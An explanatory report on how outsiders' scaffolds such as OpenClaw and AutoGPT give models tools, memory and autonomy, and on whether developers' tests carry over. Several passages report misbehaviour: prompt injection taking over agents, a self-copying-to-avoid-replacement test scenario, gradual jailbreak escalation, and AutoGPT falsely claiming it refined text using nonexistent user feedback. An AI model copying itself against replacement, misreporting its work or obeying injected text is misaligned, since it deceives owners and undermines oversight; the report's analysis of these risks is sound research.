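# AI agents built by outsiders: what happens when third parties give models tools, memory and autonomy their developers did not test

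## What does a scaffold built by an outsider add to a model?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The software runs commands, sends mail, edits files or makes purchases as the model's output directs, and continues over many steps towards a goal set by a person. The company that trained the model, its developer, often has no part in building the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API, an interface that carries requests from a customer's program to a model on the provider's computers. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In either case, a hobbyist, a software company or a university laboratory can supply the rest of the agent.

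Developers test their models before release, with tools and limits they choose. Outsiders (anyone other than the developer who builds, modifies or runs an agent on the model) then connect the same models to inboxes, company servers and payment accounts, mostly without asking the developer. If these additions change what a model can do in the world, the developer's tests cover only part of what it has released, and outsiders also affect how quickly its models gain new ways of acting. The extent of both effects depends on what an outsider adds.

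### The model and the system around it

A trained language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. It takes in text or images and produces text. By itself, it keeps no record of earlier requests, cannot open files, and does nothing between requests.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software that makes up for this. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and described four parts of a scaffold: a control loop that calls the model repeatedly, definitions of the available tools, a way of tracking what has happened so far, and a strategy for choosing what text the model receives. The designs vary widely. Aider, a programming assistant, gives the model no tools to call and leaves the user to steer, while Moatless Tools defines 37 kinds of action. But Rombaut found that every agent that left the model any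 autonomy could read, search, edit and execute code.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, proposed that auditors examine AI systems rather than models alone. A system is the model plus the prompts and databases that feed it. The paper gives the example of a model with no skill in attacking computers. If someone puts the manual for a piece of hacking software into its system prompt, the system may gain that skill without any change to the model's weights, because language models can pick up a task from instructions in their prompt. A test result therefore applies to a particular system, and anyone who rewrites the prompt creates a different one.

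### One run of the loop

Most agents repeat the same cycle, in which the model reasons in writing, takes an action and observes the result. Seven of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study rely mainly on this pattern, known as ReAct, and Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes much the same cycle for another agent framework. For example, if a shop owner asks an agent to chase suppliers who have not answered an order, the agent might decide to check the owner's email, search it for replies, and read the results before deciding whom to contact.

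1. The owner types the request into a chat app, and the scaffold picks up the message.
2. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, the conversation so far, the new request, and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes.
3. The model computes a response. An ordinary reply ends the run. Otherwise the response contains a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a function and its arguments. Here it is a search of the mailbox for messages from five suppliers since Monday.
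4. The scaffold checks the call and executes it, using the owner's mail password.
5. The scaffold adds the search result to the context. Two suppliers have not answered.
6. The scaffold sends the whole context, now longer, to the model again. This time the response is a call to the function that sends mail. The cycle repeats until a response contains no further call, or until some limit cuts the run off.

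At every step the model produces only text. The scaffold holds the password, and its code turns a line of text into a message in a supplier's inbox. In the example, the function that sends mail is an action tool because it changes something outside the model, while the function that searches the mailbox only reads.

Whoever writes or configures the scaffold decides what checks a tool call goes through before it takes effect. OpenClaw, a free agent program that spread quickly in early 2026, is a useful example because its maintainers document it closely. According to *Agent loop*, a page of that documentation, the software checks the arguments of every call against the tool's declared format before running it, and add-on code can block the call at that point. By default, each attempt by a model may run for 48 hours. A backup model that takes over gets a fresh 48 hours, and an owner can remove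 the limit by setting it to zero.

### How OpenClaw adds memory, autonomy and reach

OpenClaw is a gateway, a program that runs on the owner's machine and connects a model of their choice to chat channels, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. The owner can replace the model and keep everything else. Some users describe OpenClaw as "Claude with hands", after Anthropic's model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls the phrase catchy but almost entirely wrong, because what people install is the gateway.

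Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest independent account of such a set-up in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from anyone's real one) with 20 gigabytes of storage.

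OpenClaw stores an agent's memory as ordinary text files in a folder called the workspace. Separate files hold the agent's operating instructions, its persona and the limits on its behaviour, facts about the user, and a long-term list of preferences and decisions. The model remembers nothing between runs, so in the version that Shapira and colleagues used, the gateway pasted these files into the context on every turn, though it kept the long-term list out of group conversations. The workspace also contains daily logs, and the agent has a search tool for looking things up in them. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the gateway first prompts the model to write down anything worth keeping and then compresses the rest.

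The agent can also edit the files, including its own operating instructions. If the model adds a sentence to the instruction file in the morning, perhaps because a stranger in a chat channel suggested it, that sentence is part of its instructions by the afternoon, even though the model itself has not changed. Within a day, an OpenClaw agent's instructions may drift away from the ones a developer tested the model with, and the drift lasts until somebody notices it.

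The loading rule has since changed more than once. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's *System prompt* still described the files as loading on every turn, with some exceptions. By July, the revised page distinguished between runtimes. Under Codex, OpenAI's agent software, the gateway passes some files along as instructions and leaves the model to look up long-term memory with a tool. An August copy of OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* says the files load on the first turn of a new session. Despite these changes, editable text on the owner's disk still shapes how each session behaves.

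Autonomy comes from a timer. By default, the gateway starts a turn every 30 minutes without a human asking for it. In the February version, this "heartbeat" prompted the model to work through a short checklist, kept in another workspace file, and to raise anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the model returned a fixed phrase, which the gateway discarded without showing the owner. Scheduled jobs, or cron jobs, also start turns at set times, for example to prepare a briefing at seven each morning. An agent that can edit its own checklist could in principle keep a long project going by writing down the next steps, stopping, and continuing when the heartbeat starts the next turn half an hour later. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a heartbeat and scheduled jobs for Hermes, a rival to OpenClaw.

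Shapira and colleagues saw much tamer behaviour. Humans initiated most of what the agents did. The agents very rarely used the heartbeat or the scheduler unprompted, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, which may partly explain this, but the researchers upgraded to a repaired version on 10 February and still saw no autonomous use of these tools without explicit instructions. Memory across sessions was also unreliable. These results cover two models from early 2026 in a buggy scaffold, so they are weak evidence of a lasting limit. They do show that giving a model a mechanism for autonomy doesn't guarantee that it will act autonomously.

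OpenClaw's maintainers have made the default heartbeat do less. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the interval in October 2026 was still 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who connect through certain Anthropic logins. But the standard prompt by then told the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and owners who wanted recurring checks had to set them up. The same page describes turns triggered by events, such as the end of a long-running command. The conditions under which an agent wakes and acts therefore changed within eight months, and the change did not require a new model.

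Reach is the simplest of the three. An agent with access to a shell, a program that runs typed commands, can do most of what a person at the computer's keyboard could do. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, as well as accounts on the chat service Discord and, with much effort, email. They ran the agents on virtual machines, a precaution that an ordinary user may skip. They point out that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default access every file, stored password and service on that machine.

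OpenClaw's standing prompt contains a short safety passage against seeking power or evading oversight. The maintainers acknowledge that this is only advice. For enforcement, they point owners to tool restrictions, approval prompts, sandboxes (sealed-off areas where code can do little harm) and lists of permitted contacts. In the May version, they added that operators can, by design, disable these controls. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents with no tool restrictions.

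### Affordances and three kinds of capability

Shells, inboxes and timers are what Sharkey and colleagues call affordances, meaning anything in a system's surroundings that it can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection. The word "capability" obscures this shared role. Sharkey and colleagues divide capability into three kinds.

A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot saved on a disconnected disk still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it can obtain from its current position.

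Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. They suggest that a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so the sum lies outside its contextual capabilities. Connecting it to a web browser lets it find a calculator. Correct addition is then a reachable capability, and it becomes a contextual one once the calculator is open, even though the model has learned no arithmetic.

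Their central claim is therefore that new affordances enlarge what the system can do without changing its absolute capability. Some notation, which is not theirs, shows why. Let B(a) be the set of behaviours a system could exhibit with affordances a. Contextual capability is B(a₀), where a₀ is the set of affordances the system has now. Reachable capability is the union of B(a) over every a that the system could get to from a₀. Absolute capability is the union over every conceivable a. Adding a browser changes a₀, which enlarges the first set and usually the second. The third stays the same because it already includes everything the system could do with a browser.

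The claim is true by definition, so it needs no experiment. It is useful because it shows the limits of what a developer can know about a model. No tester can try every conceivable set of tools, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that testing behaviour can prove that a model has an ability but can never conclusively prove that it lacks one. Some abilities will therefore go unused, and perhaps unknown, until somebody supplies what the model needs to use them. This is called overhang. In 2023 Sharkey and colleagues thought that models were still too unreliable to get the most out of scaffolds, and that slightly better models might gain a great deal from them.

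The distinction between contextual and reachable matters most for affordances that lead to other affordances. A shell, unlike a calculator, lets an agent download software, and each new program is a further tool. Shapira and colleagues' agents occasionally installed packages or wrote small utilities to get past an obstacle, but more often they got stuck and a person had to step in. Giving an agent called Ash an email account took several people and a second AI system. Ash could not register through the browser, and after the researchers helped it register with ProtonMail, the login failed. They then worked out a command-line route with help from Cursor, an AI programming tool. A message from Ash arrived the next day, and email became routine for it.

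The tools in an outsider's scaffold only unlock what a model can already do, but the text in it may add new abilities. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system itself, and they say that a system's absolute capabilities differ from one prompt to another, since a model can learn from a prompt. In a scaffold like OpenClaw, the shell and mail account add affordances. The instruction files, and the task guides known as skills that the model can read when needed, may add absolute capabilities without changing the weights.

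The other concerns what a system tends to do, which Sharkey and colleagues call its propensities. A model may be able to write abusive text but nearly always refuse to. Shapira's agents had the means to work unattended but mostly waited for orders. An outsider can also change these tendencies through instructions, and a list of connected tools won't show that change.

### Who the outsiders are

The people who build these things have different positions, and the differences decide what a developer can know about them and do about them.

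Makers of open-source frameworks write a scaffold and give it away. They include OpenClaw's maintainers and the makers of the coding agents in Rombaut's study, seven of which each had more than 15,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Framework makers don't have to run any agents themselves. They influence other people's agents through default settings. For example, everyone who installs OpenClaw and leaves the settings alone gets a 30-minute heartbeat. Anyone, including developers, can inspect the framework's code.

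Businesses that build on an API sell a finished product with somebody else's model inside. Rombaut left out Cursor and Windsurf, two commercial programming tools, because outsiders can't inspect their scaffold code. The model's provider knows who such a company is, because the company has an account and has accepted the provider's terms, but the scaffold the company has built is much harder to see.

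People who fine-tune open weights can directly change a model's abilities and propensities by training it further on data they choose, and they can also add any scaffold they like. Fine-tuning can take little computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved a model's performance on various tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the computation of its original training.

One project often combines several of these roles. Shapira and colleagues took a free framework, put a proprietary model in some agents and an open-weight one in others, and wrote the agents' permissions themselves. They call the person who configures and runs an agent the "owner" and the organisation that supplies the model the "provider". The provider shapes the agent's behaviour through training and the owner shapes it through instruction files and permissions, but neither sees everything the other has done.

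### Small steps

Much current thinking about AI safety relies on iterative safety, which means releasing a technology gradually and fixing what goes wrong before going further, as engineers have long done. Sharkey and colleagues recommend a version in which developers release a system in stages, first to trusted evaluators and last to the public, with an audit before each stage and before any change to the system's affordances. They wrote this with developers in mind, but they foresaw that users might supply "novel scaffolding" after release and wanted evaluators to look for the dangers beforehand.

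The strategy works only under four conditions, and outsiders bear on all of them.

The steps have to be small. If affordances enlarge what a system can do, then connecting an existing model to a shell and a timer is a step, just as releasing a better model is, and it may be a larger step than the developer's last release.

Failures can be fixed only if someone able to act on them sees them. When an agent uses a model through an API, the results of its tool calls pass through the provider's computers as part of the context, so the provider could in principle notice many failures. If the model runs on the owner's hardware instead, the developer learns of a failure only if the owner reports it.

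The strategy requires time to correct a failure before the next step. A developer can delay its own releases, but it cannot control when a framework author publishes a new default or a user connects a new account. People disagree about whether the strategy can work without that control.

Finally, the correction has to reach the systems already in use. A provider can change or withdraw a model on its own servers for every customer at once. But a flaw in a scaffold persists on each machine until its owner updates the software, as Shapira and colleagues did halfway through their study. Developers also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

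## How soon after a model's release do outsiders turn it into an agent?

Two intervals determine whether a developer can set the pace of agent development. Connection time is the time between a model's release and an outsider getting it to work in a scaffold. If it is short, the developer has little chance to see how the model behaves in other people's software before many people depend on it there. Catch-up time is how long the developer takes to offer its own version of a feature that an outsider has given agents. If it is long, people may use the feature for months before the developer releases a version with its own safeguards.

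### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT, a free program that called GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal its user had typed in. A similar program, BabyAGI, followed on 2 April, 19 days after GPT-4, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* (April 2023). Yohei Nakajima, the Seattle venture capitalist who wrote BabyAGI, considered himself primarily an investor and was new to GitHub, Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023).

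Neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI required training a new model. AutoGPT consisted of about 7,300 lines of code that let GPT-4 search the web, copy code repositories, start further agents and post tweets. By default, the user approved each step, but could also approve a hundred at once or let the program run without limit. BabyAGI began as fewer than 150 lines of code that had the model answer a task, write new tasks based on the answer, and put the task list in order. According to Kahn, Nakajima's original version didn't act on its answers. Other developers, including the team behind LangChain, a library for linking prompts together, soon wrote versions that did.

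OpenAI itself announced plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside tools, on 23 March, nine days after GPT-4 and a week before AutoGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, a sandbox for running Python code without internet access, and connections to the services of twelve companies, including Instacart and Slack. OpenAI gave access to a small number of people from a waitlist. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email and get around safety restrictions, and OpenAI gave these findings as a reason for releasing plugins gradually.

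So the developer released tools a week before outsiders did, but outsiders took the larger step toward autonomy. A plugin acted in response to a user's request, while AutoGPT could keep choosing its own next steps. Anyone with an API key could run AutoGPT without joining a waitlist.

The 16 days also make the work look faster than it was, because Richards assembled AutoGPT largely from known parts, some of them older than GPT-4. AutoGPT could also run on GPT-3.5. In 2021 Sharif Shameem had demonstrated GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, operating a Chrome browser to buy a pair of AirPods, as Latent Space recounts. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that many developers were already trying similar ideas.

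### Why the early agents failed

VentureBeat reported that by mid-April AutoGPT had about 82,000 stars on GitHub, more than PyTorch, a library that many researchers use to train models. But a reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both programs over a couple of weeks and found no practical job that either did well.

The reviewer's best AutoGPT session took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for an invented company. The instructions specified that the company collects no user data, but the finished privacy policy listed the kinds of personal data it might collect. In another session, AutoGPT's plan for a Windows tutorial included testing it on a group of users, though there were no users. About ten seconds later, the program produced a barely changed draft and a statement that it had refined the text using their feedback. BabyAGI was asked to write five tutorials. It wrote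 one, replaced the whole task list, and started again at number one, until the reviewer stopped it.

Even a modest error rate per step can make an agent likely to fail at long tasks. Daniel Jeffries, a former chief information officer of Stability AI, told VentureBeat that AutoGPT failed in its reasoning 15 to 30% of the time. He gave no method, and he may not have meant single steps. Suppose he did, that errors are independent, and that one error spoils the task. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.85, it completes ten steps about 20% of the time and twenty steps about 4% of the time. At p = 0.7, it completes ten steps about 3% of the time. To complete fifty steps half the time, it needs p = 0.986.

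The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes, but the agents of 2023 did this badly. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, an investor's essay, GPT-4 could in principle break a task into steps but often struggled to carry them out. It would repeat a step in a loop, or make one up and get stuck, because it received little outside feedback.

Fast Company reports that Richards built AutoGPT because existing models struggled with long-term planning. Calling the model in a loop didn't solve this, and Latent Space predicted at the time that reliable planning would probably require better models.

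OpenAI's plugins weren't an early success either. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison relayed a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that they had not yet shown product-market fit, meaning enough demand. Since OpenAI's cautious version disappointed too, amateur code can't fully explain AutoGPT's troubles. The interface may have been partly to blame. Willison (2023) liked another writer's suggestion that chat was a poor way to use services that a person can operate with a few clicks.

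The models changed over the next two years. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with making possible agentic models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. The developer has a model attempt tasks, then adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. When tasks take many steps, the model gets practice in situations created by its own earlier mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, almost 15 months after AutoGPT.

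This history suggests that early agents were limited mainly by the model. Outsiders had GPT-4 running in a loop within weeks, but the loop wasn't very useful until developers trained better models. Scaffolds also improved over the same years, and a better scaffold lets a model achieve more, so the history doesn't fully separate the two causes. Running AutoGPT's 2023 code on a 2025 model would separate them better.

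### A new model by changing a setting

In 2023, someone had to write AutoGPT before GPT-4 could run in it. OpenClaw owners already have the scaffold and can change the model in its settings. They can also type a short command into the chat, according to OpenClaw's *Models CLI* documentation page. If the agent is idle, its next run uses the new model. Owners who allow all of a provider's models, rather than naming each one, can find new releases in the menu without editing anything. Hermes works similarly. According to Nous Research, the owner picks a model from a list and presses "Switch", and new sessions use it.

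FitzGerald notes in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (2026) that an agent's memory and connected accounts stay in place when its model is replaced. A new model can therefore start work on the day it is released, with months of somebody's notes and a working email account. When GPT-4 was released in March 2023, someone still had to build the memory and account connections before it could be used this way.

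OpenClaw's maintainers also encourage owners to switch, for security reasons. They recommend the strongest latest-generation model available and warn against older or weaker ones for agents that have tools or read untrusted text. In a January announcement, Steinberger, who wrote the program, advised owners to use strong models because nobody had solved prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email take over an agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The advice is reasonable for each owner, but if many follow it, the models that developers have observed for the shortest time will quickly be managing people's inboxes.

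For some models there is still a delay. The January release had to add support for two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. A provider can also limit the use of its models, as Anthropic has done with OpenClaw. The documentation shows how fast an owner can switch models, but not how many owners do so in a model's first week.

### OpenClaw since November 2025

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began OpenClaw as a weekend project. Willison (2026) traced its names through the history of its README, the file that introduces a project on GitHub. On 24 November 2025 the project was called Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "gateway for AI agents", and by 19 December, 25 days after the Warelay version, the README described a personal AI assistant.

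The agent later called OpenClaw took the name Clawdbot in early January 2026. The name played on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic asked for a change on trademark grounds, according to the project's own history. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. By then it had over 100,000 GitHub stars, and its site had drawn two million visitors in one week.

In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars. Version 2.0 came at the end of August, with 933 contributors and more than 16,000 merged pull requests (code changes accepted by the maintainers). According to TechSpot (2026), that was roughly half of all the changes the project had ever merged. A developer that had tested its model in OpenClaw in early summer would have found rather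 different software by September. In October, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

None of these figures measures how many people used the software, since people can star a project without installing it or use it without starring it. VentureBeat reported that AgentGPT, which let people run an agent on a web page, had 14,000 stars and over 280,000 users nine days after its April 2023 launch, or about 20 users per star.

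OpenClaw's stars may instead overstate its use. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a 29 September post on the project's blog, Lin (2026) wrote that actual deployment of persistent agents "remains limited" and that IT departments in most organisations ban such platforms by default. Lin had a reason to stress the bans, because the post introduced a version of OpenClaw meant to overcome them. But someone writing for a project's own blog has little to gain from understating its popularity. The feedback Lin describes came from organisations, and home use may be wider.

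### How long developers take to catch up

The best-dated case of developers catching up with outsiders is a calendar tool. It was built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let agents find and use tools offered by separate programs, called servers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), for which Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected public MCP servers, reports that an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its Claude app in April 2025, between 117 and 146 days after the unofficial server appeared, depending on the day in April. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August, between 239 and 269 days after the server appeared.

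Other pairs of dates give different answers.

| Feature | Outsider | Developer | First, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that can make purchases | Shameem's GPT-3 demonstration, 2021 | OpenAI's browser of 23 March 2023 still could not submit forms | Outsider, by more than 14 months |
| Tools for GPT-4 | AutoGPT, 30 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins, 23 March 2023 | Developer, by 7 days |
| Google Calendar | Unofficial server, 5 December 2024 | Anthropic, April 2025; OpenAI, August 2025 | Outsider, by 4 to 5 months and 8 to 9 months |
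| Personal assistant run from chat apps | OpenClaw, 19 December 2025 | Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Xiaomi, by 11 May 2026 | Outsider, by less than 5 months |

The last row relies on FitzGerald, who wrote in May that OpenClaw had prompted nearly every major Chinese technology company to launch an equivalent. The developer was also ahead of outsiders in web search. OpenAI built WebGPT, a research system that searched the web and cited what it found, and outsiders then reproduced it, according to Latent Space.

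These cases are too few for a useful average, and they probably favour outsiders, because a feature that a developer later copies is easier to remember than one it ignored. They also aren't directly comparable. The unofficial calendar server helped people who knew how to install it, while the built-in tools were available to ordinary users of Claude and ChatGPT. Some ChatGPT users may have been able to connect their calendars as early as 2023, because one of the first plugins came from Zapier, a service that links web applications.

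The calendar case also shows how much outsiders can depend on a developer's work. An outsider was able to write that server in December 2024 because Anthropic had published MCP the month before. OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI, and had offered its own early attempt at one.

A developer can also catch up by hiring the outsider. Steinberger announced his move to OpenAI less than three months after his first commit. Lin writes that OpenClaw Enterprise, the version for organisations, began at OpenAI before the company donated it to the foundation. OpenAI now runs OpenClaw agents internally with full access to codebases.

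## What do a developer's tests say about a model in someone else's scaffold?

OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents on its own code, so its staff can watch how their models behave in that scaffold. Few scaffolds get this attention. Third parties write most of the software that models run in, and much of it appears only after the developer has finished testing. The developer has to extrapolate from tests in its own scaffolds to judge how a model will behave in that software.

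A developer's test results don't hold in an outsider's scaffold if the model can do more there than it could in the developer's, or if it does things there that it refused to do in the tests. Researchers have measured ability much better than behaviour.

### How much ability a scaffold adds

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare because the tests use different scales. Gaining ten points on a maths test may take far more progress than gaining ten on a quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted each improvement into an equivalent amount of training compute, the calculation used to train a model. They studied techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as new tools, prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of further training.

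Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on some test, and scores p* once somebody adds one of these techniques. Let C′ be the compute it would take to train a model that scores p* without the technique. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If the developer would have had to spend five times as much compute to reach the same score, the gain is 5.

In one of their cases, a model proposed many solutions to each maths problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. Training the verifier on every step of the reasoning, rather than on final answers alone, raised the score by about 8 points. With a verifier trained only on final answers, a model with 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one (72% against 52%). If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or roughly 8, times the training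 compute.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some were above 20. The further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, sums and dates, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 in an elaborate agent scaffold beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt, but the scaffold made GPT-3.5 about 80 times as expensive to run.

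These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers whose authors may have chosen flattering benchmarks. A more serious problem for this subject is that the measure fails when used to compare an agent with a bare model. No amount of training lets a model without a shell run a command, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues thought comparing one agent design with another was more promising, but in 2023 they found little data.

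In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, built a series of agents on GPT-4 and compared them on 195 tasks, from repairing servers to answering science questions. The simplest agent had a success rate of 5% with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and 30% with the version of June 2023. METR then rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the rate only to 38%, and the gain was not statistically significant. AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with LangChain did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

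On this evidence, a developer had little reason to worry about outsiders' scaffolds. OpenAI's own training produced most of the gain, and two popular outside designs reduced it. METR was cautious about the result because it had tried a limited set of techniques without full access to the model, and it expected "substantial headroom to remain".

### What newer comparisons found

Two years later the differences look larger. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026), an independent researcher, tested five models in three scaffolds and published his predictions and methods before collecting the data. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

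One scaffold was the ReAct loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Another split the work among a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that reviews progress and can request revisions. In the last, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then received that plan in a fresh prompt to carry out.

The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. Many Claude runs crashed because Anthropic's API returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The first two columns of numbers leave those runs out, and the last counts them as wrong answers.

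| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, crashes counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles. Someone who used only one of those scores to compare it with another company's model could easily mistake an effect of the scaffold for a difference between the models.

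Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, to 3 for Opus, the strongest. It didn't hold on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of all when Starace excluded crashed runs, and a larger gap than Sonnet even when he included them. Davidson and colleagues had similarly noticed in 2023 that larger models often gained more from added techniques than smaller ones did. But GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a small gap, so the results don't support the opposite rule either.

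No scaffold was best for every model. Planning first and executing afterwards gave Gemini its best score on the harder questions (86%) but Haiku its worst score on the easier ones (23%).

Part of each gap may come from the tools rather than the loop, because the ReAct agents had an interactive browser instead of the search tool the others had, and they lacked a text editor. This is less of a problem here because outsiders usually change the tools and the loop together. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. The gaps might be different with it on, which is how many people use these models.

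Much smaller changes to a scaffold can also affect a score. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction in an agent built on Codex and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The new wording encouraged the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. Nobody gave it advice about the game. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, the average score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The agents also used more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so some of the gain may come from more computation.

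The same agent still scored lower than one that Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent organised the work by level and attempt, and used a script to decide when to restart a lost game, but it had no extra facts about the games. When Rodionov moved only the general agent's restart decision into a script, the difference shrank by roughly 34 to 60%, even though the model had already read the rule that the script followed. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, also did better with the specialised design.

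A scaffold can also lower a model's performance, even when the model's own developer built it. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office tasks, such as gathering exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet, and varied how much material they had to process. At 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of the tasks in a plain ReAct loop and 26.7% in Claude Agent, Anthropic's own framework.

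Zeng and colleagues read the records to find out why. The framework encouraged the model to use subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a task in parallel. The model launched many of them on the course-website tasks without giving them the tools they needed. The subagents returned nothing useful, and their reports filled the context. The model then had to start again by itself, made more careless mistakes as the context lengthened, and made up some of the quiz and assignment details. With 75 tasks at each length, a drop of seven points is five or six tasks, so chance may explain part of it.

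Another Anthropic feature, programmatic tool calling, had the opposite effect. The model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, which keeps intermediate output from filling the context. Opus 4.5 reached 49.3% with Anthropic's version and 40.0% with an imitation that Zeng and colleagues built. They suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to the software Claude used in training. If so, developers have an advantage in getting the best performance from their own models, at least until outsiders work out what that software does.

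Memory had mixed effects too. With a tool for saving and retrieving notes, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 30.7%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 10.7% to 8.0%, a difference of only two tasks. A developer can't assume that persistent memory of the kind OpenClaw gives every model will help or hurt a particular model until somebody tests it.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Many safety tests resemble questionnaires. The tester describes a situation in a few lines and asks the model what it would do, often with a choice of answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests assume a model's answers to described situations indicate how it will behave in real ones when it runs in a scaffold. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization.

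They illustrate the problem with a model that learns it will be replaced. The questionnaire version tells the model that it works at an AI company, that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent working at the company would instead find a cheerful email announcing a new version of some model, mixed in with lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a conversation about research papers. It would have to notice for itself that the email concerned it, and nobody would suggest copying.

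This example illustrates a difference in inputs, one of the four differences the argument depends on. Small changes of wording can change a model's answers a great deal, even when the meaning stays the same. If a model predicts its own behaviour differently when the same situation is described in two ways, at least one of the predictions is wrong.

An agent with a shell also has far more possible outputs than a model answering a questionnaire, which may allow only three answers. The agent can combine simple commands in countless ways, and these combinations are hard for a tester to judge because each command may look harmless alone.

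An agent also acts repeatedly, responding to the results of its earlier actions, so an early mistake or a stranger's message can influence everything that follows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) work especially well over long conversations. One method, gradually escalating the requests, succeeded against GPT-4 56% of the time.

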